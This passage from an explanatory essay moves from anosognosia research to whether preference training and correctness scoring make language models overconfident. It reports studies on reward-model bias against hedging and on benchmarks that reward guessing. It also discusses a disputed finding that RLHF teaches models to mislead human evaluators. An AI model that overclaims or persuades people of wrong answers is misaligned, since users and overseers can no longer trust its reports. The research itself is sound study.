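Suppose a woman rates her ability to tie a knot at 9 out of 10, and this belief has a precision of 4. She tries and fails, and the signal from the attempt corresponds to a rating of 1. If the signal has a precision of 12, *w* is 3/4 and her rating falls from 9 to 3. If brain damage has reduced the signal's precision to 1, *w* is 1/5 and her rating falls only to 7.4. Her failure is equally bad in both cases, and the calculation does not take into account what she wants to be true.

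The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for the account. If each failure provides separate evidence, twelve imprecise signals carry as much weight as one signal with a precision of 12, so the woman's rating should fall to 3 after a dozen failed attempts. A paralysed person fails at something many times a day, so if imprecise signals were the only cause, awareness should gradually recover. Many patients do recover this way, but N.S. was still unaware after more than a year.

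Kirsch and colleagues suggest why repeated failures might not change patients' general beliefs about their abilities. Patients may treat each failure as specific to a particular time and place. One patient admitted being unable to put on a pair of gloves just then, but added, "If we were at home, this would be no problem."

Langer and Bogousslavsky trace the idea that patients fall back on the past to Barkman, who proposed a century ago that patients without sensation from the left side revert to the memory of being well. The predictive account adds a rule for how much weight that memory should have relative to new evidence.

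This account also involves emotion, but no motive to avoid the truth. The insula helps represent the body's internal state and mark events as important. Besharati and colleagues think that patients with a damaged insula have trouble feeling that new information about the arm concerns them personally. A theorist could add a motive to the formula by giving unwelcome signals less weight than welcome ones. Fotopoulou co-wrote the 2014 paper on defence, so she seems not to regard the two accounts as incompatible.

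### Testing the predictive account

Kirsch and colleagues tested the predictive account with two-handed tasks. They couldn't measure precision directly, so they used the patients' stated confidence and the severity of their neglect as substitutes.

For tasks on the left, the formula based on confidence was detectably wrong, and the one based on neglect fitted better. Kirsch and colleagues had expected this because they think precision is an estimate the brain makes without the person's awareness. For tasks on the right, neither formula was detectably wrong.

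This modestly supports the account. With only 11 unaware patients, a flawed formula could pass the test because there is too little data to expose its errors. The researchers also used a single neglect score per patient for both sides. According to the formula, a patient with severe neglect should therefore learn little from a failure on either side, so it does not explain why patients learned more on the right.

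Another result fits the idea of imprecise signals more directly. The unaware patients seemed less confident than the aware ones about how well they had just done, as we would expect if their evidence was vague. But a person reluctant to admit a failure might also claim to be unsure about it.

### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts can explain why a patient goes on saying that a paralysed arm works. They make different predictions about other situations.

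| Situation | Distress the patient cannot manage | Too little doubt | Imprecise signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient sees that the arm has not moved | Strong distress, though perhaps brief or hidden | Little surprise or alarm | A weak reaction to signals from the affected side |
| An examiner gets the patient to check the arm | Reluctance or excuses | A clear gain in awareness | A gain that may not last |
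| A therapist makes the loss easier to bear | A gain in awareness | Little change | Little change |
| Clues contradict a belief about something neutral | Normal learning | Poor learning | Normal learning if the clues are clear |
| A result on the affected side is better than the patient expected | Normal learning | Poor learning | Poor learning |

The word puzzle best fits the account based on doubt. But Kirsch and colleagues' patients attempted the task and mostly saw that they had failed, and many still returned to a high prediction. They did check, so a missing urge to check can't fully explain these cases. Vuilleumier would need to say that their beliefs were also too rigid.

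Unexpectedly good results would be a particularly useful test, because patients who want to avoid painful facts have no reason to ignore pleasant ones. Researchers could ask patients how many objects they expect to find on their left, then arrange the task so that some find more than they predicted and others fewer. If unaware patients learned from the good results but not the bad ones, that would be evidence of a motive. If they learned poorly from both, imprecise signals or a lack of doubt would be a better explanation. Some healthy people also pay more attention to good news, so researchers would have to compare unaware patients with patients who know they are paralysed.

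### Damage to the insula and the striatum

Besharati and colleagues used brain scans to find out which patients became more aware after criticism. Those who improved less tended to have damage in the front of the insula, the putamen and nearby white matter. The putamen is part of the striatum, a region of the basal ganglia that helps people learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. The researchers suggest that damage to these areas weakens both signals from the body and the motivation to learn from them.

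In a related finding, Kirsch and colleagues reported that patients who still made high predictions after failing on the left tended to have damage in areas that included the insula and the putamen. In the analysis of predictions made before trying, the amygdala and the hippocampus were among the areas that stood out, but the insula and the putamen were not. This seems to connect the insula and the putamen with learning from failure. But the researchers analysed how high the later predictions were, not how much they had changed, so a patient whose predictions started high and stayed high would contribute to the result.

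Both analyses were small. Besharati and colleagues had scans from 15 patients in their main experiment. Kirsch and colleagues had 26 patients, used a lenient statistical threshold and called their analysis exploratory. They built on a 2019 study of 174 patients, the largest until then, which linked anosognosia to broken connections in a network that directs attention to important events. Damage to a connection can disrupt regions that look intact on a scan, so the effects may extend beyond the insula and the striatum.

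The findings make it likely that damage to areas involved in emotion and learning contributes to anosognosia, but they don't favour one mixed account over another. Vuilleumier can say that damage to the striatum removes the drive to respond to errors, while Fotopoulou can say that it makes the errors imprecise. A supporter of the defensive account can say that patients with this damage found the criticism harder to bear and so defended themselves more.

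### Recent opinion

Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) think that several mechanisms probably act together, since each explanation accounts for only some of the facts. They see difficulty in updating beliefs as the common factor. One woman they describe finally told her doctor, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When asked very soon afterwards whether she believed it, she said no.

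They find evidence both for and against a protective motive, and consider a strict division between organic and psychological causes somewhat artificial. This position is sensible, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement among the three mixed accounts. All three hold that patients fail to update their beliefs, but they differ over whether the cause is distress, a lack of doubt or imprecise signals.

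Gainotti (2026) favours the motivational reading. He notes that patients' answers often fluctuate and contradict each other during treatment, and he gives particular weight to DT's distress and avoidance. He thinks this supports the idea that damage to a right-sided regulation system leaves patients with an "overwhelming difficulty in tolerating aversive emotional states". *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of differences between the hemispheres, describes his earlier finding that unawareness in degenerative brain disease often goes with right-sided damage. Damage to the right frontal lobe mattered much more when patients lacked insight into emotional aspects of their personality or behaviour.

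Opponents can reply that a link with emotion does not establish a motive, and some of the research Gainotti discusses supports them. He took part in a study of semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words, objects and people. Patients with the right-sided form were less aware of their trouble recognising faces, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the loss of an automatic feeling of familiarity. This explanation is closer to Vuilleumier's account than to a defensive one, because the patients lacked a feeling that would have alerted them to the problem.

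Gainotti also summarises a review of treatments for anosognosia, which found that patients' improvements lasted longest when therapists had them compare what they intended to do with what they did, or watch themselves from outside. If patients were defending themselves against a painful fact, we might expect repeated evidence of failure to make them more defensive, as it perhaps did with DT. The predictive account explains the benefit more simply, since these treatments give patients clearer evidence. A defence theorist could answer that a supportive therapist also helps patients bear what they learn.

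The claim that patients have an overwhelming difficulty with painful feelings has less direct support. In Besharati and colleagues' experiment, mood differed between criticism and praise about as much in unaware patients as in aware ones, and nobody reacted very strongly. But it is far easier to hear that you are doing badly on a word test than that you are paralysed. A fairer test would compare how aware and unaware patients react to equally serious bad news about something other than the arm, such as a family illness, delivered at a time when they had to hear it anyway.

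## How can a person who cannot know be told apart from one who will not admit?

Clinicians who treat people with brain injuries have to act before researchers agree on a theory. If a patient insists that her memory is fine, the clinician must judge whether she is unaware of the problem or resisting knowledge of it, because the two call for different treatment. The American neuropsychologist George Prigatano has worked on this distinction for decades. His *Disturbances in higher order consciousness encountered in neuropsychological rehabilitation and assessment* (2024) still treats impaired self-awareness and denial of disability as separate conditions, each with its own signs.

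### Perplexed patients and angry ones

Much of this research concerns people who have had a severe blow to the head. They more often overlook poor memory or bad judgement than paralysis. Prigatano and Sherer (2020), in *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases After Moderate to Severe*, define impaired self-awareness as a failure to experience a disability, caused by damage to the brain regions involved, and denial of disability as an emotional reaction, often automatic, that keeps frightening thoughts out of awareness.

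In 1998 Prigatano and Klonoff published a rating scale that lists ten signs of each condition. The clinician ticks the signs the patient shows, and more ticks mean a more severe problem. Prigatano and Sherer regard seven or more as severe, but they base that threshold on clinical experience and nobody has validated it.

The most useful signs appear when the clinician shows the patient a mistake. Someone with impaired self-awareness looks perplexed or indifferent, doesn't dispute the result, and may cautiously consider it. Someone in denial resists it, and may call the memory test unfair or agree that his memory is poor but insist that it doesn't affect his work. He may also lose his temper or demand that everyone stop discussing it. Prigatano and Sherer give particular weight to attempts to discourage others from raising the problem, presumably because someone unaware of a problem has no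 reason to avoid discussing it.

But sincere people get angry too. If doctors told a healthy woman that her memory was failing and she couldn't go back to work, she would dispute the tests and eventually refuse to talk about them. Prigatano, in *Disorders of Behavior and Self-Awareness*, describes a 34-year-old man who injured the front of his brain in a fall at work. He was combative when people found him, told the hospital doctors that he thought he had flu, and insisted on leaving. About a year later, during psychotherapy, he looked at his brain scans and burst into tears, saying that the injury seemed real to him for the first time. Prigatano thinks the damage had taken away the feeling of familiarity that normally makes a fact seem real, and he warns therapists not to call such patients deniers too quickly. But the man could also have cried because he had finally stopped denying the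 injury, so even a year of observation didn't settle which explanation was right.

The same patient can be unable to know about one problem and unwilling to admit another. Prigatano suggests that widespread damage on both sides of the brain leaves a patient with almost no knowledge of the disability. As some areas recover, the patient learns enough to be frightened but not enough to understand what has happened. Some patients then defend themselves against what they half know. Others fall back on the habits they used to get their way before the injury, which can look like denial. Awareness can also be selective, so a man might resist talking about his memory and have no idea that he has become rude.

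Terneusen, Winkens and colleagues (2021), in *Impaired self-awareness and denial of disability in a community sample of people*, tried the scale on 78 people about three years after their injuries. It took less than ten minutes. Different raters agreed closely, with agreement of 0.93 for impaired self-awareness and 0.84 for denial on a measure where 1 is perfect. Scores on the impaired self-awareness items also tended to rise and fall together (0.82 on a similar measure of consistency), but scores on the denial items did so less (0.65), so "denial" here may cover several different reactions.

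Raters who agree that a patient is angry may still be wrong about why, so researchers have to check the scale's interpretation against something other than the patient's manner. Terneusen and colleagues found that impaired self-awareness was worse in people with more severe injuries and lower scores on cognitive tests. Denial was almost unrelated to the severity of the injury, as we would expect if it isn't a direct effect of the damage.

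The evidence that denial protects people from anxiety is weaker. Patients with more denial reported slightly less anxiety (a correlation of −0.22), which Prigatano and Sherer interpret as the effect of a defence. But they also list anxiety as a characteristic of denial, so the opposite correlation would also have fitted their account. A person who won't admit to a bad memory may also not admit to anxiety on a questionnaire. Terneusen and colleagues found no link between denial and either avoidance or other psychological defences, although an earlier study of 27 adults by Kortte and colleagues had linked denial to avoidance. Terneusen and colleagues may have missed the strongest deniers, because only 42% of the people they approached agreed to take part, and some relatives said that the patient became angry at the suggestion.

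### A box of candy for an impossible task

Incentives can help test what a patient knows without relying on the patient's manner. Someone who knows about a disability but would rather not say so might reveal that knowledge if rewarded for acting on it. Researchers apply similar reasoning when they tell AI models that they will lose marks for wrong answers.

The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran offered a choice of tasks to three elderly stroke patients who denied that their left side was paralysed. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes the experiment. Patients could win a small box of candy or a similar prize for a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, or a much larger box for a two-handed task, such as tying a bow. Two other patients had the same paralysis and also neglected their left side, but knew they were paralysed. They chose the one-handed task without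 hesitation. The three unaware patients chose the two-handed task in 15 of 16 trials according to Shreeve, or 17 of 18 according to Ramachandran's own paper, *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995). They fumbled with the laces or scissors, said nothing or made an excuse such as arthritis, and chose a two-handed task again the next time.

The patients kept choosing tasks that exposed their disability in front of a doctor. A patient who secretly knew about her paralysis would have had nothing to gain from that choice. By stacking the blocks instead, she could have won a guaranteed prize and avoided embarrassment without mentioning her arm. The patients' choices are hard to explain if they were only hiding what they knew, and are better evidence of real ignorance than anything they said.

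The choice doesn't require complete confidence, however. A person who wants to win as much as possible should choose the two-handed task whenever

chance of success × value of large prize > value of small prize.

If the large prize is worth three times as much as the small one, a patient who thinks she has a 40% chance of tying the bow should try. Ramachandran could have measured the patients' confidence by gradually raising the value of the small prize until they switched to it. A patient who switches only when the small prize is worth 90% of the large one must be nearly certain that both hands work.

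We also don't know whether the patients cared about the prizes. One of them scolded Ramachandran for offering candy to a diabetic. If the prize meant little to her, she could have made her choice out of a wish to seem capable. Ramachandran apparently didn't vary the prizes or compare these choices with choices made for no prize, so we can't tell whether the incentive had any effect. Repeated choices by three people who seemed not to remember their earlier failures are also less informative than single choices by 16 people would have been.

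Even if the patients were sincere, their brains might have registered the paralysis. A former journalist who had repeatedly failed to tie a shoelace later told a student that she had done it "with both hands". Ramachandran thought the emphasis sounded oddly defensive, since people with two working hands don't usually mention them. But she had just spent a session choosing between one-handed and two-handed tasks, which is reason enough to mention them. Another patient, Mrs. M., admitted the paralysis after Ramachandran put cold water in her left ear, and said correctly that she had been unable to move the arm for several days. She may have worked this out from how long she had been in hospital. If she remembered it, the knowledge had been stored all along without affecting what she said, which would be a readout failure. The choice experiment shows only what knowledge patients can use to make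 a decision, and they may have stored more.

Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, in *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, adapted the idea for a much larger group, but without prizes. They showed stroke patients 16 pairs of drawings, each with a one-handed and a two-handed task, and asked which would be easier for them now. Of the 71 patients with usable answers, 22 chose as if they had two good arms. They averaged 236 out of 405, close to the 241 of healthy people, while aware patients averaged 387. The unaware patients could therefore judge how hard a task was, but did not take their paralysis into account.

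On a separate questionnaire, 33 of the 71 patients rated their ability to do two-handed tasks much higher than their caregivers did, yet 15 of those 33 passed the choice test. Those 15 may have had knowledge that they did not express when asked directly, as some patients did in tests of implicit knowledge. But the researchers set a strict threshold for failing the choice test, and some patients had only a partial weakness, so a few of the 15 may have been mildly unaware on both measures. Still, Ramachandran's three patients can't represent everyone who denies a paralysis.

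### Paying healthy people to be accurate

People without brain damage also overrate themselves, and researchers can recruit enough of them to compare those paid for accuracy with those who are not. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) asked in *Why the unskilled are unaware* whether people who do badly on a test overestimate their scores because they are unable or unwilling to judge them accurately.

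Forty-six people at a shooting competition took a ten-question test on gun safety. Each received $5 for taking part, and some could double it if their average confidence came within five percentage points of their score. Overall, confidence was 28 percentage points too high. The offer of extra money did not make confidence more accurate, and it may have made the worst performers more overconfident.

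Ehrlinger and colleagues raised the prize from $5 to $100, and showed students the banknotes, because $5 might be too little to get someone to admit something unflattering. Fifty-seven students took a 20-question logic test. The researchers then offered some of them the $100 for estimating their score exactly, or a smaller prize for coming close. Because the offer came after the test, it could affect only the estimates. Nobody won the $100, two students won the smaller prize, and the estimates were no more accurate than those of students who had been offered nothing. In another experiment, students who expected to justify their answers to a professor were, if anything, more confident than the others.

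Ehrlinger and colleagues conclude that poor performers cannot see how badly they have done. The results make simple face-saving unlikely, because few students would give up a chance at $100 to avoid writing down a low number. But the bottom quarter of the logic group contained only 16 people, and perhaps half of them were told about the money, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The experiment also doesn't explain why poor performers couldn't judge their scores. Ehrlinger and colleagues think that the skill needed to answer a question is also needed to recognise a wrong answer, but *Skill and self-knowledge* disputes this.

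Rewarding accuracy can also introduce a new error. In *Reducing cheap talk*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) had people study 60 words and predict how likely they were to remember each one. One group could earn up to five cents for each accurate prediction. In two experiments with 257 people in all, the payments made participants markedly overconfident. Paid participants were slightly better at telling the words they would remember from those they would forget in one experiment, but not in the other.

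The payment rule may have distorted the predictions somewhat, because someone who was 70% sure of remembering a word would earn the most, on average, by claiming to be 100% sure. But it also rewarded someone who was 30% sure for saying 0%, so it doesn't easily explain a general rise in confidence. Bröder and colleagues suspect that the prospect of winning makes people optimistic. They cite experiments in which possible gains raised confidence while possible losses reduced overconfidence somewhat. If a reward makes people both more honest and more optimistic, the two effects could cancel out, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that nobody had been concealing anything.

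### When people have deceived themselves

Payment sometimes reveals withheld knowledge. Supporters of rival political parties often disagree about plain economic facts, but offering them money for correct answers cuts the disagreement roughly in half. Stressing that accuracy matters works about as well. Many of these people evidently knew, or could work out, a better answer than they would otherwise have given.

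A reward for accuracy has much less effect when a motive has already changed what the person believes. In the two experiments of *Deception and self-deception*, 688 people did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had performed better than other people. The researchers then asked everyone in private how well they had done and paid them for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest, even though they had nothing to gain from exaggerating in private. The prospect of persuading someone had therefore probably changed their beliefs, and the payment for accuracy did not reverse that change.

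To detect that kind of motive, researchers can change how much the truth matters to the person. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, varied how personally relevant a task about visual puns seemed after people had finished it. Poor performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. Because the task was already over, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to people's wish to feel good about themselves. But people may instead assume they are good at things that matter to them, and use that assumption to guess a score they can't otherwise judge. Under either explanation, the fact that Ehrlinger and colleagues couldn't improve estimates with money doesn't rule out a motive.

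Offering a larger reward doesn't always resolve the objection that a prize was too small. Bröder and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya with stakes of about a month's income, in which people worked longer on reasoning problems but became only marginally more accurate. For patients, researchers could test whether the reward is large enough by asking people who know they are paralysed to pretend that they aren't, and then offering them the same choice of tasks and prizes. If the pretenders stopped pretending in order to win and the unaware patients still chose the shoelace task, a weak reward would no longer be a good explanation. The unaware patients might still have deceived themselves, because a person who sincerely believes that both hands work will choose the larger prize whatever produced the belief.

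## Do human raters reward AI answers that sound confident?

In the experiments with people, researchers offered a reward and checked whether participants' answers changed. Preference training acts on a language model more directly, by adjusting it until its answers earn more reward. For this to produce overclaiming, raters must prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, the reward model must learn this preference, and training must shift the language model's answers to match.

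### From a rater's choice to a model's manner

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers with the same content, such as "The war ended in 1648" and "I think the war ended in 1648, but I'm not sure," and choose the confident version 60% of the time.

The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores represents how often raters choose one answer over the other:

share choosing the confident version = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

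The reward model's loss on each pair is −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The average loss is lowest when the formula gives 60%, which requires a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Developers then trade this reward off against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is the size of that penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give an equivalent formula, in which the reward is β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For two versions of an answer, this means:

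new odds = old odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

If the language model was equally likely to give either version and β is 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives the preferred version 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

| Raters choosing the confident version | Reward gap | New odds, penalty of 1 | New odds, penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
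| 52% | 0.08 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 |

These odds assume that training is ideal and runs to the end. In practice, developers often stop earlier, and answers differ in many ways besides tone. But the calculation shows why a preference too slight to notice in any single rater could still matter.

The example also assumes that raters like confidence equally whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose they chose the confident version 60% of the time for right answers and 40% for wrong ones. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would then learn from the same training to hedge on its errors. A model that couldn't tell them apart, and was right half the time, would do equally well on average with either tone. Preference training encourages overclaiming only if raters also reward confidence in wrong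 answers, perhaps because they don't notice the errors.

### What raters miss and what they reject

Raters seem to miss more errors in assertive answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, but the researchers found errors in 24.6% of a sample they checked themselves. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

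The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 answers in each style and were not neutral judges, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the difference between the styles was large. The crowdworkers reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in the assertive answers, but more than half as many in the cautious ones.

Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This is weaker evidence that raters prefer confidence, because the instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater would have good reason to mark this answer down regardless of its tone.

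Critics of preference training sometimes assume that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty, as DeVilling does in *The Polite Liar* (2025). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, checked this in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). When raters compared two texts directly, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than those that stressed certainty.

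So these raters slightly disliked expressions of doubt but didn't favor declarations of certainty. They may not have disliked the doubt itself, since the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. If they did, the effect is large enough to matter. If raters chose the plain text 54.5% of the time and the hedged one 45.5%, the formula with a penalty of 0.1 gives odds of about 6 to 1 against hedging.

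A plain answer may also be enough to make a model seem confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's reply. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a plain statement, about as often as when the opening expressed certainty. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

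### When doubt is useful

People who must act on an answer have more reason to welcome a hedge than people who only pick the better of two texts. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost a point for relying on a wrong one. When the AI hedged only on its errors, they soon learned to ignore nearly every hedged answer and trust nearly every confident one. Other participants used an AI that was sometimes confidently wrong in the early rounds. After it stopped making these errors, they still made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for participants whose AI had at first hedged on some correct answers.

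*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar benefit when researchers placed hedges on exactly the statements the AI got wrong. People accepted 34% of those statements instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. But when the system's own measure of uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones were hedged, and the researchers found no significant effect on acceptance.

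So a hedge is valuable when the system can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither study measured which answers people liked, so they don't show that raters would reward well-placed hedges. But they suggest that raters might judge hedges differently if they had something to lose by approving a wrong answer.

### Reward models can exaggerate the preference

A reward model can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues used a publicly available reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, giving it only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

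If those scores follow the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between a plain opening and a hedge implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters' actual preference was far weaker. However, the test was artificial, because the reward model was trained on complete answers and these replies never named a city.

Leng and colleagues added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to two copies of the same complete answer, one high and one low. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high confidence score, even for answers that the original dataset listed as worse. Raters are very unlikely to have taught the models this directly, because preference datasets rarely contain such scores. The models may have learned to penalize hedging words and extended that penalty to low scores, or they may have picked up the association between high confidence and better answers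 from their pretraining text.

A more recent paper, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), confirms the bias against hedging. The researchers tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking, by comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". All five gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated directly. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

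A well-designed reward model should give a direct correct answer at least as much reward as a hedged one, so some penalty for hedging is appropriate. But these reward models also penalised hedging when the answer was wrong. When Fein and colleagues removed the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models evidently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

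Developers can also write grading instructions that don't favor confidence. A grading prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 out of 5 to an entirely wrong answer stated confidently, 2 to an entirely wrong answer stated without confidence, and 3 to "I don't know". This removes the reward for bluffing only if the grader can tell that the answer is wrong, which Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had trouble doing.

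### Do the trained models change?

Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the bias from reward models, but Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models at different stages of training suggests that they do. Before preference training, models asked to express how certain they were hedged more often than they stressed certainty. Afterwards, they stressed certainty more often. This is compatible with raters' slight dislike of expressions of certainty, because the question required the model to express some level of certainty. A plain answer was therefore not a good option, and the reward model scored "I'm certain" well above a hedge.

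Leng and colleagues provide better evidence of cause. They adjusted a reward model to favour low confidence scores on answers that the dataset listed as worse. They then trained two copies of Llama3-8B, a small language model, on the same questions, one with the original reward model and one with the adjusted version. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.222 with the original and 0.121 with the adjusted version on a test of common sense, and 0.096 and 0.027 on science questions. The two copies were about equally accurate, so the original reward model's bias towards high confidence scores seems to have caused much of the difference.

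Ordinary preference training, in which developers didn't ask for confidence scores, had less consistent effects. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of six tests after training. On the science questions, the error fell from 0.093 to 0.068 and accuracy rose from 87% to 91%. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence rose from about 97% to 98%, and its calibration improved because its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

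A well-known experiment seemed to show that preference training teaches models to persuade raters of false answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the training, they approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers about the stories that they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For faulty programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

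In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward model was never given the story, so it could not reward an answer for being right. The language model was given only the beginning of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can learn to write more convincing arguments but not to be more accurate.

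When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. With the shortened stories, the newer model learned little but again did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or other details of the setup, as well as on the missing text.

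Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often have no time to check a long text. This describes many raters reasonably well, but it limits the finding to a much narrower claim, that training can reward persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. Chandna and colleagues examined only one of the three setups in detail and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests of a program, so it provides little evidence about whether raters prefer a confident tone. Even in the story task, invented quotations and more consistent arguments often persuaded people, and neither is the same as a confident tone.

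### A confident tone and a false estimate

A model that is right about 70% of the time might give that figure when asked for a percentage, but otherwise write "The answer is..." every time. Its tone would be misleading even though its numerical estimate was accurate. Most of the evidence about raters concerns tone, so it does not show that preference training has also distorted models' estimates of their own accuracy.

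OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 examined the probabilities that the model internally assigned to the possible answers in a multiple-choice test. These matched its accuracy closely before post-training, the stage that includes preference training, and less closely afterwards. Leng and colleagues cite the report as evidence that preference training makes models overconfident, and suggest that training may have made the probabilities more extreme.

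Sharpening can happen even if raters don't prefer a confident tone. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% probability of being right and answer B 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. Raters choose A 60% of the time because they think it is correct. With a drift penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds for A by 58, from 1.5 to 1 to about 86 to 1. The model now gives A a probability of about 99%, although A is no more likely to be right. GPT-4's loss of calibration is therefore weak evidence about what raters like, and it doesn't show that the model lost the information behind its original estimate.

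Newer models' stated percentages are still too high on average. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. But most of the models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. Reward models that generally gave higher scores to higher stated percentages would not by themselves produce that pattern. It seems more likely that the models' confidence varies too little with difficulty.

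When models predicted how long people would live, calibration error was 0.150 for ordinary chat models and 0.037 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The models differed in many ways, including whether developers had also rewarded them for correct final answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

Models can even use more hedging words when they give their answer a higher probability, so a reader would be wrong to take "perhaps" as a sign of a low one. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that seven models wrote before choosing an answer. "Maybe" and "perhaps" tended to go with a higher probability on the final choice. Instructing the models to avoid such expressions reduced calibration error in most of them, but so did instructing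 them to use them, so the words themselves may not have raised the probability.

The usual fault in models' answers seems to be a lack of hedging, as the preference data would lead us to expect, while explicit claims of certainty seem rare. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, but only 2.1% used assertive language. When a question left out a necessary detail, only 5.7% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed. Models did hedge more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), so hedging was some indication of error, but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were still wrong.

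## Does right-or-wrong scoring teach models to overclaim, and can other rewards undo it?

Human raters sometimes reward a confident error because they don't notice it. A program that checks answers against a key doesn't have this weakness, and developers now use such programs for much of their training. In reinforcement learning on correctness, a model might attempt a maths problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. But even a perfect checker can encourage overclaiming if it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

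### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. Students follow the same reasoning when they leave no blanks in a multiple-choice exam.

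Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model graded answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up information.

Such tests can rank a less reliable model higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the paper. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

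A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. The average score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the rule for when to answer:

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer with a 70% chance |
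|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
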